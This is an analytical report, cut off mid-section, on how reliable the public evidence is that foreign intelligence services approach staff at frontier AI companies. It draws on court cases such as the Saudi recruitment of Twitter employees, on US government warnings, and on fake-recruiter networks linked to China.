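# Public evidence of foreign intelligence approaches to staff at frontier AI companies, and how reliable it is

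## What is an intelligence approach, and what would prove one?

An intelligence approach occurs when someone contacts a person on behalf of a foreign intelligence service, openly or under a false pretext, to obtain information or cooperation. The traditional targets are soldiers, diplomats, officials and defence engineers. Since 2023, governments, companies, reporters and former employees have said that foreign intelligence services also approach people at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general AI models and include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Some of these statements include court records, while others offer nothing an outsider could check.

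Frontier AI companies employ researchers who devise training methods, engineers who keep the computing clusters running, and many others who work on security, policy, sales or hiring. A state might want different things from each group. Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and whoever copies them has the model without paying to train it, but copying them requires access to the right machines. Training methods are easier to take because much of that knowledge is in people's heads, such as which mixture of data worked or which expensive experiment failed, and a researcher can reveal it over dinner without copying a file. Staff who have never trained a model often know the company's plans, such as release dates, chip orders and dealings with governments.

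Recruitment usually has four stages. The first is spotting, when the service picks out someone with useful access, and perhaps with debts, a grievance or family abroad. The second is contact, often about something harmless. The third is cultivation, when the service builds trust over time through favours, paid consulting or friendship before asking for anything sensitive. In a honey trap, cultivation is a romantic or sexual relationship started to obtain information or leverage. The fourth is the request. Someone who goes along with it is an asset, a person who serves an intelligence service without being its officer, and may not know whom they are serving. A fake recruiter, who poses as a headhunter, consultant or employer, can get through contact and cultivation quickly because real recruiters also ask engineers about their work.

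The purpose of an approach becomes clear only when the person making it asks for something. An engineer who grows uneasy and stops replying before then can describe the exchange accurately, but cannot say what that person would have asked for. Many honest reports of approaches will therefore describe only an odd exchange and a suspicion.

### Things that resemble an approach

News stories group intelligence approaches with three other kinds of event. The first is theft by an employee acting on their own initiative, who may want to start a company or sell the secrets later. US prosecutors charged the Google engineer Linwei Ding with stealing AI trade secrets, for example, and such a charge can succeed even if no foreign officer ever contacted anyone. The second is phishing. The sender may well be a state, but it wants a password or a click, and the recipient matters only as a way into the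 network. The line blurs when a fake recruiter chats with someone for a month and then sends an infected file. The third is a job application under a false identity, in which an outsider tries to get hired instead of approaching someone who already works at the company. North Korean IT workers have been hired this way at many Western firms.

Ordinary poaching is harder to distinguish from an intelligence approach, because a rival's recruiter may want the same know-how as a foreign service and may be just as flattering. The difference is who is paying and whether the job exists. When a security team tightens its vetting or warns staff about strangers at conferences, this shows that the team is worried, perhaps with good reason, but not that anyone has been approached.

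Four questions separate an approach on AI staff from these neighbours:

1. Contact: did the contact happen at all?
2. Disguise: did the person making it hide its purpose?
3. State: did a foreign state stand behind it?
4. Selection: did that state choose the person for their work on AI?

A contact can be an intelligence approach even without disguise, as when an officer says who he is and offers money. But an open contact may also be ordinary diplomacy or business, so the other three answers matter more in those cases.

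### What each kind of evidence can show

The table ranks evidence roughly by how much checking stands behind it and how much its author stands to lose by being wrong.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Specific acts, beyond reasonable doubt, after the defence has answered | Whatever the offence does not require, often including who contacted whom first |
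| Criminal charge | Named people, dates and acts, with probable cause behind them | Guilt |
| Official attribution | That a government will publicly blame a particular state | The grounds, which often stay secret |
| Company statement carrying legal liability | An event the company was willing to describe to investors, a regulator or a court | Usually the state behind it; many risk warnings describe only what might happen |
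| Named first-hand account | The contact, as told by someone whom others can question | Who sent the stranger, and why |
| Corroborated anonymous account | That the contact probably happened, if the sources are independent | The sources' identity and interests |
| Uncorroborated anonymous account | That a reporter found somebody credible | Almost everything else |
| Assertion without a stated basis | That the speaker made the claim | Whether anything happened |

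Most accounts are weakest on attribution, the judgment that a particular state or group was behind a contact. The engineer who received the message can seldom trace it. Governments have the means to do so through counterintelligence (the work of detecting and stopping foreign intelligence activity), but they often cannot publish what they know without exposing how they know it. Apparent corroboration may also be circular reporting, in which several sources appear to confirm a claim but all drew on the same origin, as when three newspapers quote one briefing.

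The order is only a guide, and a low rank does not make a claim false. Someone who kept the messages may prove a contact better than a minister who alludes to "hostile actors". A conviction does not settle all four tests either. Under US law, economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government, which a thief can do unprompted. A foreign-agent charge accuses someone of acting for a foreign government without notifying the Attorney General. A conviction on this charge would be stronger evidence of an approach, because prosecutors must prove that a foreign government or official directed or controlled the person. But they need not prove that secrets or an intelligence service were involved, or that the foreign side made the first contact.

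### Saudi Arabia and the Twitter employees

Saudi officials' dealings with two Twitter employees in 2014 and 2015 are unusually well documented, so the tests can be tried on them. *Criminal Complaint*, by FBI special agent Letitia Wu (2019), sets out the meetings, calls and payments almost day by day. Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa, which meant looking after prominent users. In April 2014 a public relations firm working for the Saudi embassy asked Twitter to verify a Saudi news personality's account. Abouammo was given the task, and he invited the firm to send him any other requests concerning the Saudi government. A month later a US-Saudi business council asked him to arrange an office tour for some "entrepreneurs". It is unclear whether anyone had singled him out by then or whether the requests came to him only because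 he handled such things.

One of the visitors on 13 June was an official whom Wu did not name. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit later identified him as Bader Binasaker, a close aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the Saudi crown prince, in an opinion reprinted in the *Joint Appendix* (2026) to Abouammo's Supreme Court case. On the day of the tour, Binasaker emailed about verifying the prince's account. A phone call of under two minutes followed the next day, and then photographs of the visit. All of this was ordinary business for someone in Abouammo's job.

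In early December Binasaker travelled to London for one day to see Abouammo, who was there for a Twitter event. Binasaker gave him a Hublot watch, and they discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account with more than a million followers that accused the royal family of corruption. Within a week, according to Wu, Abouammo had looked up the email address behind the account. By the end of February he had done so on seven days, and he had no work reason to. In January Binasaker sent him a file on the account's supposed offences, with a note referring to their talk in London. On 13 February 2015 Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account opened ten days earlier in the name of Abouammo's father. After Abouammo left the company, Binasaker sent two more payments of $100,000, in July 2015 and January 2016.

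The second employee, Ali Alzabarah, was an engineer who helped keep the site running. Wu alleges that Ahmed Almutairi, the head of a Saudi marketing company, phoned Alzabarah in February 2015, had dinner with him that week and later acted as a go-between. In May Alzabarah flew to Washington for less than twelve hours, telling his wife that a royal office had asked him to come. A week later he began looking up users in bulk, and by November he had looked up more than 6,000. On 6 June he viewed four accounts, and that day someone saved a note about the same four in Binasaker's email account. The note included a login time for one user that was later than any Twitter had lawfully disclosed to the Saudi authorities. When Twitter confronted Alzabarah in December, he said he had been curious, and he left for Saudi Arabia the next morning.

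The charges against Alzabarah and Almutairi remain allegations, because neither has faced a jury. The Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* included the usual reminder that a complaint "merely alleges that crimes have been committed", and said both men were believed to be in Saudi Arabia.

Abouammo did stand trial, and in August 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted him on six counts, including acting as a foreign agent, fraud, money laundering and falsifying a record, and acquitted him on five other fraud counts, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. His lawyer had conceded that he broke company rules by not reporting the watch and $100,000, but called the gifts "pocket change" by Saudi standards, according to The Vibes. The evidence that he handed anything over was circumstantial. He and Binasaker had used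 WhatsApp, investigators never recovered the messages, and the trial judge acknowledged that there was "no direct evidence" of the transfer. There is more direct evidence of data reaching Binasaker in the other case, which no jury has heard. Abouammo had denied to the FBI that he passed on private data, but by 2026 the point was hardly in dispute, as his own lawyers, Linker, Smarandoiu and colleagues (2026), stated as fact in *Petitioner's Brief* that he had given a Saudi official personal information about a dissident.

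Courts have since replaced Abouammo's original sentence of 42 months in prison and reversed one of his convictions. In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions but threw out the sentence because the trial court had calculated the victims' loss by an outdated measure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). *Brief for the United States* (Sauer, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2026) dates the new sentence, time served and two years of supervised release, to July 2025. On 11 June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed his conviction for falsifying a record, an invoice he had made up for the FBI at his home in Seattle. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Venue for Falsification Charges* (2026) explains that the law requires that offence to be tried where the falsification took place. The ruling did not affect the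 foreign-agent and fraud convictions (Raymond, 2026, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*), and the justices sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit.

Eight years passed between the office tour and the verdict. At that pace, an approach made in 2024 would reach a verdict in 2032, so the shortage of verdicts about AI staff today is weak evidence that nobody is approaching them.

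The evidence on the first test is strong. Emails, phone records and photographs document the contact, and Abouammo told the FBI about the London meeting and the watch.

The state test was harder to meet. On appeal, Abouammo argued that Binasaker held no public office. The judges pointed to a May 2015 visa application that listed the Royal Court as Binasaker's employer, to his email address at the prince's private office, and to Abouammo's own descriptions of him. Whatever his title, they wrote in the opinion in the *Joint Appendix*, "he was acting for the Kingdom, and Abouammo knew this." They did not call him an intelligence officer. The case therefore fits the definition of an intelligence approach only if a royal aide who pays for dissidents' identities is doing an intelligence service's work, though it would be pedantic to deny that he is.

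The case passes the disguise test less clearly than the other two. Binasaker never hid whom he worked for, and much of what he asked for, such as verifying accounts and dealing with impostors, was help that Twitter expected Abouammo to give. But the business contact hid its purpose. Wu states that Binasaker was cultivating Twitter employees to get private user data that Saudi Arabia could not obtain elsewhere, and Abouammo would not have learned that from a tour for entrepreneurs or a request to verify an account. Payment through a relative's account abroad then helped hide the arrangement from Twitter.

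The case fails the selection test. The Saudi side wanted email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which help to locate a user, and got them through a partnerships manager and a site engineer, neither of whom needed such data for his job. Nothing in the charges concerns AI. The conviction proves that a foreign government recruited an employee inside a San Francisco technology company, and the case shows how ordinary the early contacts can look. The claim that a state has done the same to someone because of their work on AI needs separate evidence.

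## What have governments said about spies targeting AI staff?

US officials warned repeatedly in 2026 that foreign spies were after American technology, and they became more direct about AI companies during the year. In March an FBI official explained how spies recruit people online, without singling out AI companies. By December the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was saying that foreign services were targeting the companies' "people". None of these officials described a case in which a foreign service approached an AI researcher, or said how many such cases there had been.

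### Methods and motives, March to July

Roman Rozhavsky, who runs the FBI's Counterintelligence and Espionage Division, described a method he called "virtual recruitment" in a video that the FBI (2026) posted on 23 March. A foreign officer, or someone working for one, sets up a consulting company on a social platform or job site and offers the target paid work. The first task is harmless, such as writing a white paper on geopolitics for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. Later tasks call for classified information or trade secrets. AI makes the invented company look professional and can keep the conversation going without the clumsy English that used to give such people away. These details come from Citizen Portal's *FBI official warns of AI-enabled 'virtual recruitment' that targets cleared workers* (2026), an AI-generated summary that misspells Rozhavsky's name. However, the law firm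 Steptoe described the same progression of tasks in its own account of the video.

The method Rozhavsky described targets people rather than networks and could be used to approach an AI engineer, but he was not talking about AI engineers in particular. According to Steptoe, he said that foreign actors want source code, research data and manufacturing processes, and that their targets range from the most advanced technology to agriculture.

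He also said that when someone asks for a white paper or a consultation, "that is usually a foreign intelligence officer or one of their agents". Taken literally, this can hardly be true for an AI engineer, since investors and market researchers also pay specialists for their time. The remark is sensible as advice to be careful, but it can't be used to estimate how many of an engineer's unsolicited messages come from spies.

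The FBI gave a real example of the method in June, when the Justice Department announced that it had disabled 13 websites. Rozhavsky attributed the fake consulting companies behind them to China's intelligence services, and the targets he mentioned were current and former holders of US security clearances. The seizures are good evidence that a state hides behind fake employers, but nothing in the announcement ties the targets to AI. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have also issued a bulletin on fake recruiters.

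The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), published on 5 June, is mostly about how the military and intelligence agencies should adopt AI, but one paragraph deals with the security of the companies that build it. In it, President Trump gave the secretaries of war and energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the NSA 120 days (until 3 October) to form partnerships with "willing" companies. Their help "may include" intelligence about threats, joint exercises in attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses, better protection for data centres, and "assisting with personnel vetting".

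Vetting means checking the backgrounds of applicants and staff, so its inclusion in the offer suggests that somebody in the White House regarded insiders as a risk. It does not show that a foreign service had approached any of them. The only attack the paragraph mentions is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one and requires no insider. Vetting may catch an applicant with undisclosed ties to a foreign government, but it would do little against the kind of approach Rozhavsky described, because a well-vetted engineer can still get a flattering message from a fake consultancy. Trump separately ordered a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" within 90 days, which would be a natural place for any particular cases the drafters had in mind.

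Congress took up the subject twice that summer. On 25 June the House committee on competition with China heard from witnesses including David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Magnier (2026) reported in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* that some witnesses said decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures. The hearing dealt with economic espionage, which can take place without recruitment.

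The House Intelligence Committee's hearing on 21 July produced the more striking headline, Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Witnesses discussed AI along with drones, cyberattacks and influence operations. The hearing was part of a yearlong review of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, according to the committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026). Four former officials spoke about espionage, and what they had seen themselves differed from what they inferred.

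Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, made the statement closest to the headline's claim. He said that anyone at the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, would today be "looking at frontier model companies". Cilluffo was reasoning about what he would want in the ministry's position. His argument is good, but it isn't evidence that any Chinese officer has contacted AI staff.

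H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that the campaign against terrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms. He was speaking more from experience, but it was mainly experience of the government's own priorities, and he left the White House in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI and had held office much more recently, said that foreign intelligence now targets private companies too and that AI could help to detect human spies. Seth Jones, a former official at US Special Operations Command, said that many individual states were poorly equipped to deal with Chinese spying. None of the four described an approach he had seen or investigated in the remarks that Defense One quoted, though any of them may have read classified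 reports that they could not repeat in an open hearing.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, took the argument from motive further at a later hearing of the same committee. His *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age* called frontier AI companies "prime targets for foreign intelligence services" and listed three threats to them: hacking, insiders and distillation. His example of an insider was the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, whom a jury had convicted in January. Feith said Ding stole the company's files while secretly building a business in China. The case illustrates the risk from employees with access, but Feith did not suggest that a foreign intelligence officer had approached Ding.

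### From the OpenAI arrest to the NSA's statement

The statements in October followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national. On 13 October prosecutors unsealed a complaint accusing the engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Kash Patel, the FBI director, said that the bureau viewed protecting "American SI innovation" as "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities". (Two weeks earlier, Trump had ordered agencies to use "super intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence".) Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, promised to protect American intellectual property "from foreign threats". Both remarks appeared in a Justice Department press release, which CFW (2026) reposted on the forum Free Republic as *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*.

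Patel and Clayton could point to a named defendant and a physical device, which is more than Rozhavsky or the witnesses in Congress offered about AI companies. But the engineer is charged only with a single count of intercepting conversations. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty and that, by early December, prosecutors had not charged him with acting for a foreign government. Soon after the arrest, The Washington Post noted that the government had not said whether he was acting alone, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). Reading Clayton's "foreign threats" as a finding about the engineer therefore goes further than prosecutors have.

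Clayton also had a new organisation to promote. He said the case showed why the Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal work on AI, was so important. Trump had announced the force only nine days before the complaint became public, and had put Clayton in charge of it (Xinhua, *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts*, 2026).

The Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force, announced on 5 November, is a different body with nearly the same name. It coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI and is its main link to Clayton's group, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026). Its job includes making sure that the technology is not "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad", as quoted in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (Bonk, 2026). Those bad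 actors include foreign states, but the concern is what they might do with AI, not whether they approach AI staff. The task force could prosecute someone who recruits an AI researcher, but its creation is not evidence that anyone has recruited one.

Meanwhile the administration had disbanded an older team that focused more closely on technology theft. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which the Justice and Commerce departments ran together from early 2023, had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. Six people told The New York Times that it no longer existed, according to IANS's summary of the newspaper's 2 December report. A White House official replied that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology. If fewer investigators are looking for technology theft, fewer cases will reach the public, even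 if foreign services are as active as before.

On 8 December the NSA made the most direct US statement so far. It said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" AI companies' "models, research, and people", according to Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*. In terms of the four tests, the statement asserted that states are involved and that they choose these people for their work.

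The NSA did not mention contact or disguise, and it did not name a country. An intelligence service can target an engineer by breaking into her phone or stealing her password, without ever speaking to her, and the NSA did not say whether it meant that or recruitment. The agency was also defending itself. It began by denying reports that it was "slowing down advances in technology", then described its work with the companies as collaboration. Critics say the NSA gets in the companies' way, so it has an obvious reason to stress the danger it protects them from. Still, the NSA reads foreign communications and may well have seen a foreign service discuss its targets, so its statement should count for more than the same statement from a think tank.

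### Denials, warnings and appeals on the Chinese side

China's government has publicly rejected at least one such accusation. On 5 November three House committee chairmen described a business executive linked to Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as a "publicly reported" Chinese intelligence asset. China's Foreign Ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated", according to IANS, and Huang told House committee leaders that he did not believe she was a spy. The denial concerned one person and a chipmaker, so it does not settle anything about staff at frontier AI companies. It would carry little weight anyway, because a government would deny sending a spy whether or not it had. The chairmen's description is also weak evidence. They relied on press reports that had relied on US officials, so this may be circular reporting.

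China's Ministry of State Security gives Chinese citizens similar warnings about foreign spies. Since opening an account on the messaging platform WeChat in 2023, it has regularly warned scientists, students and officials that foreign spies will try to befriend them. In August of that year it announced the case of a man surnamed Zeng, who worked for a Chinese military-industrial group and had gone to Italy to study. The ministry said a CIA officer at the US embassy in Rome won him over with dinners, outings and trips to the opera, then offered him money and help moving his family to the United States in return for military secrets. This is a typical case of cultivation, and it is described in more detail than the contact in any of the American warnings about AI. However, outsiders can't check it any more easily, and Zeng was valuable for what he knew about the Chinese military.

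The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and say afterwards whom they had met. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, the authorities feared that travellers might talk too freely or that the US might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. The advice would also make sense if officials expected foreign services to approach Chinese researchers, but the two reported fears could explain it even if no approach had taken place.

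The US government openly seeks Chinese informants. In October 2024 the CIA published instructions in Mandarin for contacting it safely, and in May 2025 it released two Mandarin videos for Communist Party officials who had become disillusioned or afraid. None of this material was made for AI researchers. But NSPM-11, the memorandum in which Trump offered to help American companies with vetting, also told the intelligence agencies to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies". Collection can mean reading published papers or intercepting messages as well as recruiting people, so the order does not prove that the CIA has approached an AI researcher in China. Still, Cilluffo's argument applies equally in Beijing. A Chinese official who reads the order and the CIA's appeals together has good reason to warn researchers, even if he has never seen a case of one being approached.

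### Why agencies warn without giving cases

Intelligence agencies may say little about an approach in order to protect their sources. Suppose the FBI knows about an approach to an engineer because the NSA intercepted an officer's report to headquarters, or because the officer is secretly working for the Americans. Even a vague public description might be enough for the foreign service to work out how the FBI knew. In *25 Years After 9/11*, his written testimony for the July hearing, Jones gave the need to protect sources and the fear of escalation as reasons why governments are slow to attribute covert operations. He was writing about hostile acts short of war in general, from sabotage to cyberattacks, but both reasons apply to recruitment.

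Governments also have reason to keep quiet while an investigation is open. If an engineer reports a suspicious consultant, the FBI may ask the engineer to keep replying so that it can learn what the consultant wants and who else is in touch with him. Publicity would end that contact. Many approaches never lead to a prosecution, because the engineer stops answering and the intelligence officer is in another country. There is then no criminal complaint or trial to make the approach public, and neither the engineer nor the employer has much reason to disclose it.

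Another possible explanation, besides secrecy, is that the agencies do not have many cases. Feith complained to Congress that the government has no systematic way of noticing when a private company becomes important enough for foreign spies to want its technology. He also said that a founder who receives a suspicious foreign approach "should know whom to call", which suggests that some do not. If nobody reports an approach, the FBI has no case, and the NSA will know of it only if it happens to intercept something. A Pentagon agency collects reports of suspicious contacts from cleared defence contractors and universities, but its published totals do not list AI companies separately.

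Agencies sometimes make exceptions to this secrecy. In June the FBI named fake consulting companies and blamed China for them without saying how it knew. It could presumably do the same for a fake consultancy that had targeted AI researchers, if it had found one and no longer needed to watch it. That it hasn't is slight evidence against such cases being common, but only slight, because agencies choose what to reveal for many reasons.

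A warning that cites no specific case is still evidence of approaches, because an agency that has seen them is more likely to issue a warning than one that has not. The strength of the evidence depends on the size of that difference. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an agency that had seen foreign services approach AI staff would issue a warning 90% of the time, and one that had only reasoned as Cilluffo did would do so 60% of the time. The warning would then multiply the odds that the agency has seen approaches by 1.5, moving a reader who started at even odds to 3 to 2, which is far from proof. Details that only an investigator could know would move the odds much further, as would a claim that embarrassed the agency making it. Further warnings from other agencies add less, because the FBI, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence share what they know.

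The speakers also benefit if people believe that the threat is large. Former officials at the July hearing wanted more resources for protecting AI companies, Feith wanted the intelligence agencies to set up a formal effort to protect private technology, and Rozhavsky wanted companies to bring their suspicions to the FBI. The NSA needs the companies to cooperate, because the partnerships in NSPM-11 are voluntary. They may still be right, since officials who had found a serious threat would ask for the same things. Other officials may have the opposite incentive. The administration has been easing limits on sales of advanced chips to China, to Buchanan's annoyance, and officials who want that trade to grow may prefer not to accuse Beijing of recruiting American engineers.

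## Have fake recruiters been shown to target AI engineers?

Nobody has shown publicly that a foreign intelligence service used a fake recruiter to approach an engineer at a frontier AI company. There is much better evidence that China uses fake recruiters against officials, soldiers and people who write about policy. The same method could work on engineers, and some writers assert that it is already being used on them, but they offer little evidence.

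### The Five Eyes bulletin

The Record's *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders* reports that the domestic security services of the Five Eyes countries described the method on 3 June 2026, in their first joint bulletin of this kind. The services blamed China's military intelligence services.

The FBI's *Safeguarding Our Secrets* describes fake recruiters who are intelligence officers or their associates. They pose as employees of a consultancy, think tank or personnel firm that claims to be outside China. This cover company advertises for foreign policy or defence analysts on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, and the recruiters rank the CVs by how likely each applicant is to have sensitive information. Any interview takes place online and may include questions about the applicant's contacts in government.

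The next steps match the method Rozhavsky described in March, and the payments are similar. The applicant writes a trial report on a subject such as China's relations with another country, or international trade, and the client then asks for more privileged information. By then, the applicant has already taken the client's money for harmless work and has a reason to keep the client happy. The conversation usually moves to an encrypted messaging app at some point, and the money often comes from the account of someone the applicant has never met.

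The agencies list three groups of targets: holders of security clearances, military personnel, and people with indirect access to government information, such as academics, journalists and think tank employees. AI and technology staff are not on the list. The broader phrase "anyone with access to classified or privileged information" could cover them, but the agencies say the Chinese services want military, political and economic intelligence, and the trial reports are the kind a policy analyst would write. At an AI company, the most likely targets of this scheme would be staff who deal with governments or hold clearances for defence work.

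Canada's version is slightly more relevant to AI engineers. The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* adds that foreign services recruit people in sensitive positions in "the public, private and academic sectors", and that successful recruitment gives those services technology of strategic interest. It does not mention AI either. Some press coverage went further than the agencies had. The headline of TechRepublic's *Chinese Spies Using LinkedIn, Job Sites to Recruit Western Workers* (2026) is broad enough to include any engineer in California.

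AI staff may still be targets even though the bulletin does not mention them, because it deals only with military intelligence. The Ministry of State Security, which Cilluffo expected to be looking at frontier AI companies, is a separate organisation. The agencies also gave no specific cases, though they said that some recruits had faced prosecution or lost their jobs or clearances. The 13 fake consulting sites that the US government seized the same month also targeted government and military personnel, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Shuts Down 13 Chinese-Linked Fake Job Sites*. Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026) noted that Beijing has repeatedly called such accusations "pure fabrication and malicious slander".

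### The network aimed at laid-off federal workers

Researchers outside government have traced some of this outreach. In February 2025, soon after the Trump administration began laying off federal workers, a company called Wavemax Innov placed an advert on Craigslist's Washington page offering "Job Opportunities for Recently Laid-Off U.S. Government Employees". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2025), a Washington think tank, connected Wavemax to three other supposed consultancies and headhunters, and to Smiao Intelligence, an internet services company in China that appears to be real. Wavemax presented itself as a research institute in Singapore, but much of its website's code came from the site of a roofing company in New Jersey, and its homepage still mentioned "Damage Roofing Repair".

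FDD checked passive DNS records, which show where a website has been hosted in the past. From December 2024 to March 2025, all five companies' sites were on one server owned by the Chinese company Tencent. The server hosted nothing else. Four of the sites shared a security certificate, and an error message on one of the fake headhunters' sites exposed a database table with "smiao" in its name. This is strong evidence that one party in China built all the sites.

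The evidence that Chinese intelligence was behind the network is weaker. FDD called it a "likely" intelligence operation, mainly because it resembled earlier ones, such as Jun Wei Yeo's. Yeo, a Singaporean, set up a fake consulting company, collected more than 400 CVs and passed them to Chinese intelligence operatives. Over 90% of the CVs came from military and government staff with clearances. He pleaded guilty in a US court in 2020 to acting as an agent of a foreign power. According to court records, the operatives had told him to ask whether targets were unhappy at work or short of money.

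The Yeo case shows that Chinese intelligence has used this method, so a network that copies it this closely deserves suspicion. But a web developer such as Smiao could also have built fake consultancies for a private client. Reuters' *Secretive Chinese firms target laid-off US government workers for recruitment* (2025) drew on FDD's research before FDD published it, but Reuters reporters also made their own checks and found a vacant field at Wavemax's address in Singapore. A man listed as an employee of RiverMerge Strategies, another company in the network, told them that two contacts he knew as "Eric" and "Will" paid him $1,000 or $2,000 every two or three months to post job listings. Reuters could not establish whether the network was linked to the Chinese government or had recruited any former federal workers. The Chinese embassy said it was unaware of the companies.

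Cybersecurity Dive nevertheless called the network "a Chinese government-backed intelligence operation", leaving out FDD's qualifier "likely". Nextgov's *Now accepting applications* (2026) reported that other efforts of this kind, which used fake jobs and consulting work to target former US officials, had produced results and did not seem to be slowing.

### The messages to ICIJ reporters

The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) received two such offers after publishing an investigation into how China pursues its critics abroad. ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists* describes each offer in enough detail to judge it separately.

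A man calling himself William Harrison, from a risk consultancy supposedly in Singapore, offered $300 for "professional analytical and commentary articles", with bonuses for good ones, but did not specify a topic. When he moved the conversation to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong number and a Chinese name. This is good evidence that he used a false identity and a hint of where he was, but it does not show who employed him.

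Gregory Thompson, supposedly of a New York firm, asked for help with research on China's repression of the Uyghurs, then sent a link to a document on which he wanted "professional insights". The link looked like ones that Chinese state-backed hackers had sent while impersonating ICIJ journalists. Citizen Lab, a group that investigates digital threats, had analysed that campaign and found targets in Asia, Europe and the United States. This resemblance is the only evidence connecting Thompson's message to the Chinese state, but the connection is still stronger than for Harrison's. Thompson's message also looks more like phishing than recruitment, since the offer of consulting work led to a link that may have been meant to steal files.

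Both men pursued journalists who had just embarrassed Beijing, and neither asked about technology.

### What the large counts measure

Security services have also published totals in the tens of thousands, but these do not by themselves show that AI staff were among the people approached. In April 2021 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said it knew of more than 10,000 cases over the previous five years in which "malicious profiles" had approached British nationals on professional networking sites. It thought the figure was probably conservative, according to Dunton (2021), in *Civil servants warned of spying link to social media contacts*. The BBC's *MI5 warns of spies using LinkedIn to trick staff into spilling secrets* gave the figure as a number of people rather than cases, reporting that fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 UK nationals.

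By May 2022 the period had changed as well. The UK government's press release *New app to counter malicious approaches online* said that over 10,000 people had been targeted "in the last year". In the same press release, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, spoke of over 10,000 "disguised approaches" but gave no period. Ten thousand over five years is an average of 2,000 a year, a fifth of what the later version implies. It seems more likely that someone drafting the press release misremembered the period than that MI5 had counted another 10,000 in twelve months.

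The larger figure is a 2023 British intelligence estimate, cited by FDD, that people acting for the Chinese state had used LinkedIn to approach over 20,000 people in Britain. FDD does not say what period the estimate covers or how it was made. The 2021 count covered hostile states in general, so the two figures do not show that approaches doubled.

The German count covers a clearer period and has some published evidence behind it. A task force at the BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence service, studied fake social media profiles for nine months in 2017. BfV head Hans-Georg Maassen then said that Chinese agents posing as consultants, headhunters or researchers had targeted more than 10,000 Germans, mainly on LinkedIn. CBS News' *German intelligence agency warns of alleged Chinese cyberspying* reported that the BfV named eight of the profiles and six front organisations, so outsiders could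 at least examine those. But it is unclear here too what was counted. Ynetnews reported that the profiles had "contacted" these people, while the Italian news site Stol.it wrote of attempts at contact and added that the service assumed many more cases had gone unrecorded. China's Foreign Ministry responded by asking German organisations to "speak and act more responsibly", according to DW.

Maassen described the campaign as an attempt to infiltrate parliaments, ministries and government agencies. The German interior ministry likewise wrote in its *Verfassungsschutzbericht 2017*, a summary of the year's threats, that Chinese services were shifting towards political espionage, though they remained interested in business, science and technology.

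Calculating a rate for AI staff would require the number approached and the number employed over the same period, but none of these announcements broke down its count by occupation. The closest they come to mentioning AI companies is McCallum's inclusion of "high-tech business", alongside government and academia, among the places where foreign spies were trying to build relationships. The counts cover people in Britain and Germany, while most of the best-known frontier AI companies are American. The German count and MI5's 10,000 also predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

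The totals may also count an ignored connection request the same as months of cultivation. FDD quotes William Evanina, a former head of US counterintelligence, as saying that it is more efficient to sit in China and send friend requests to thousands of people than to send spies abroad to recruit one. If each request counts as an approach, a high total mainly reflects how easy requests are to send.

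### Claims about AI researchers

Max Lesser, the FDD analyst who uncovered the network aimed at federal workers, told Reuters in March 2025 that it was targeting "former government employees and AI researchers". This is the most specific published claim that fake recruiters have pursued people who work on AI, but FDD's full memo, published in May, contains only one small piece of evidence for it.

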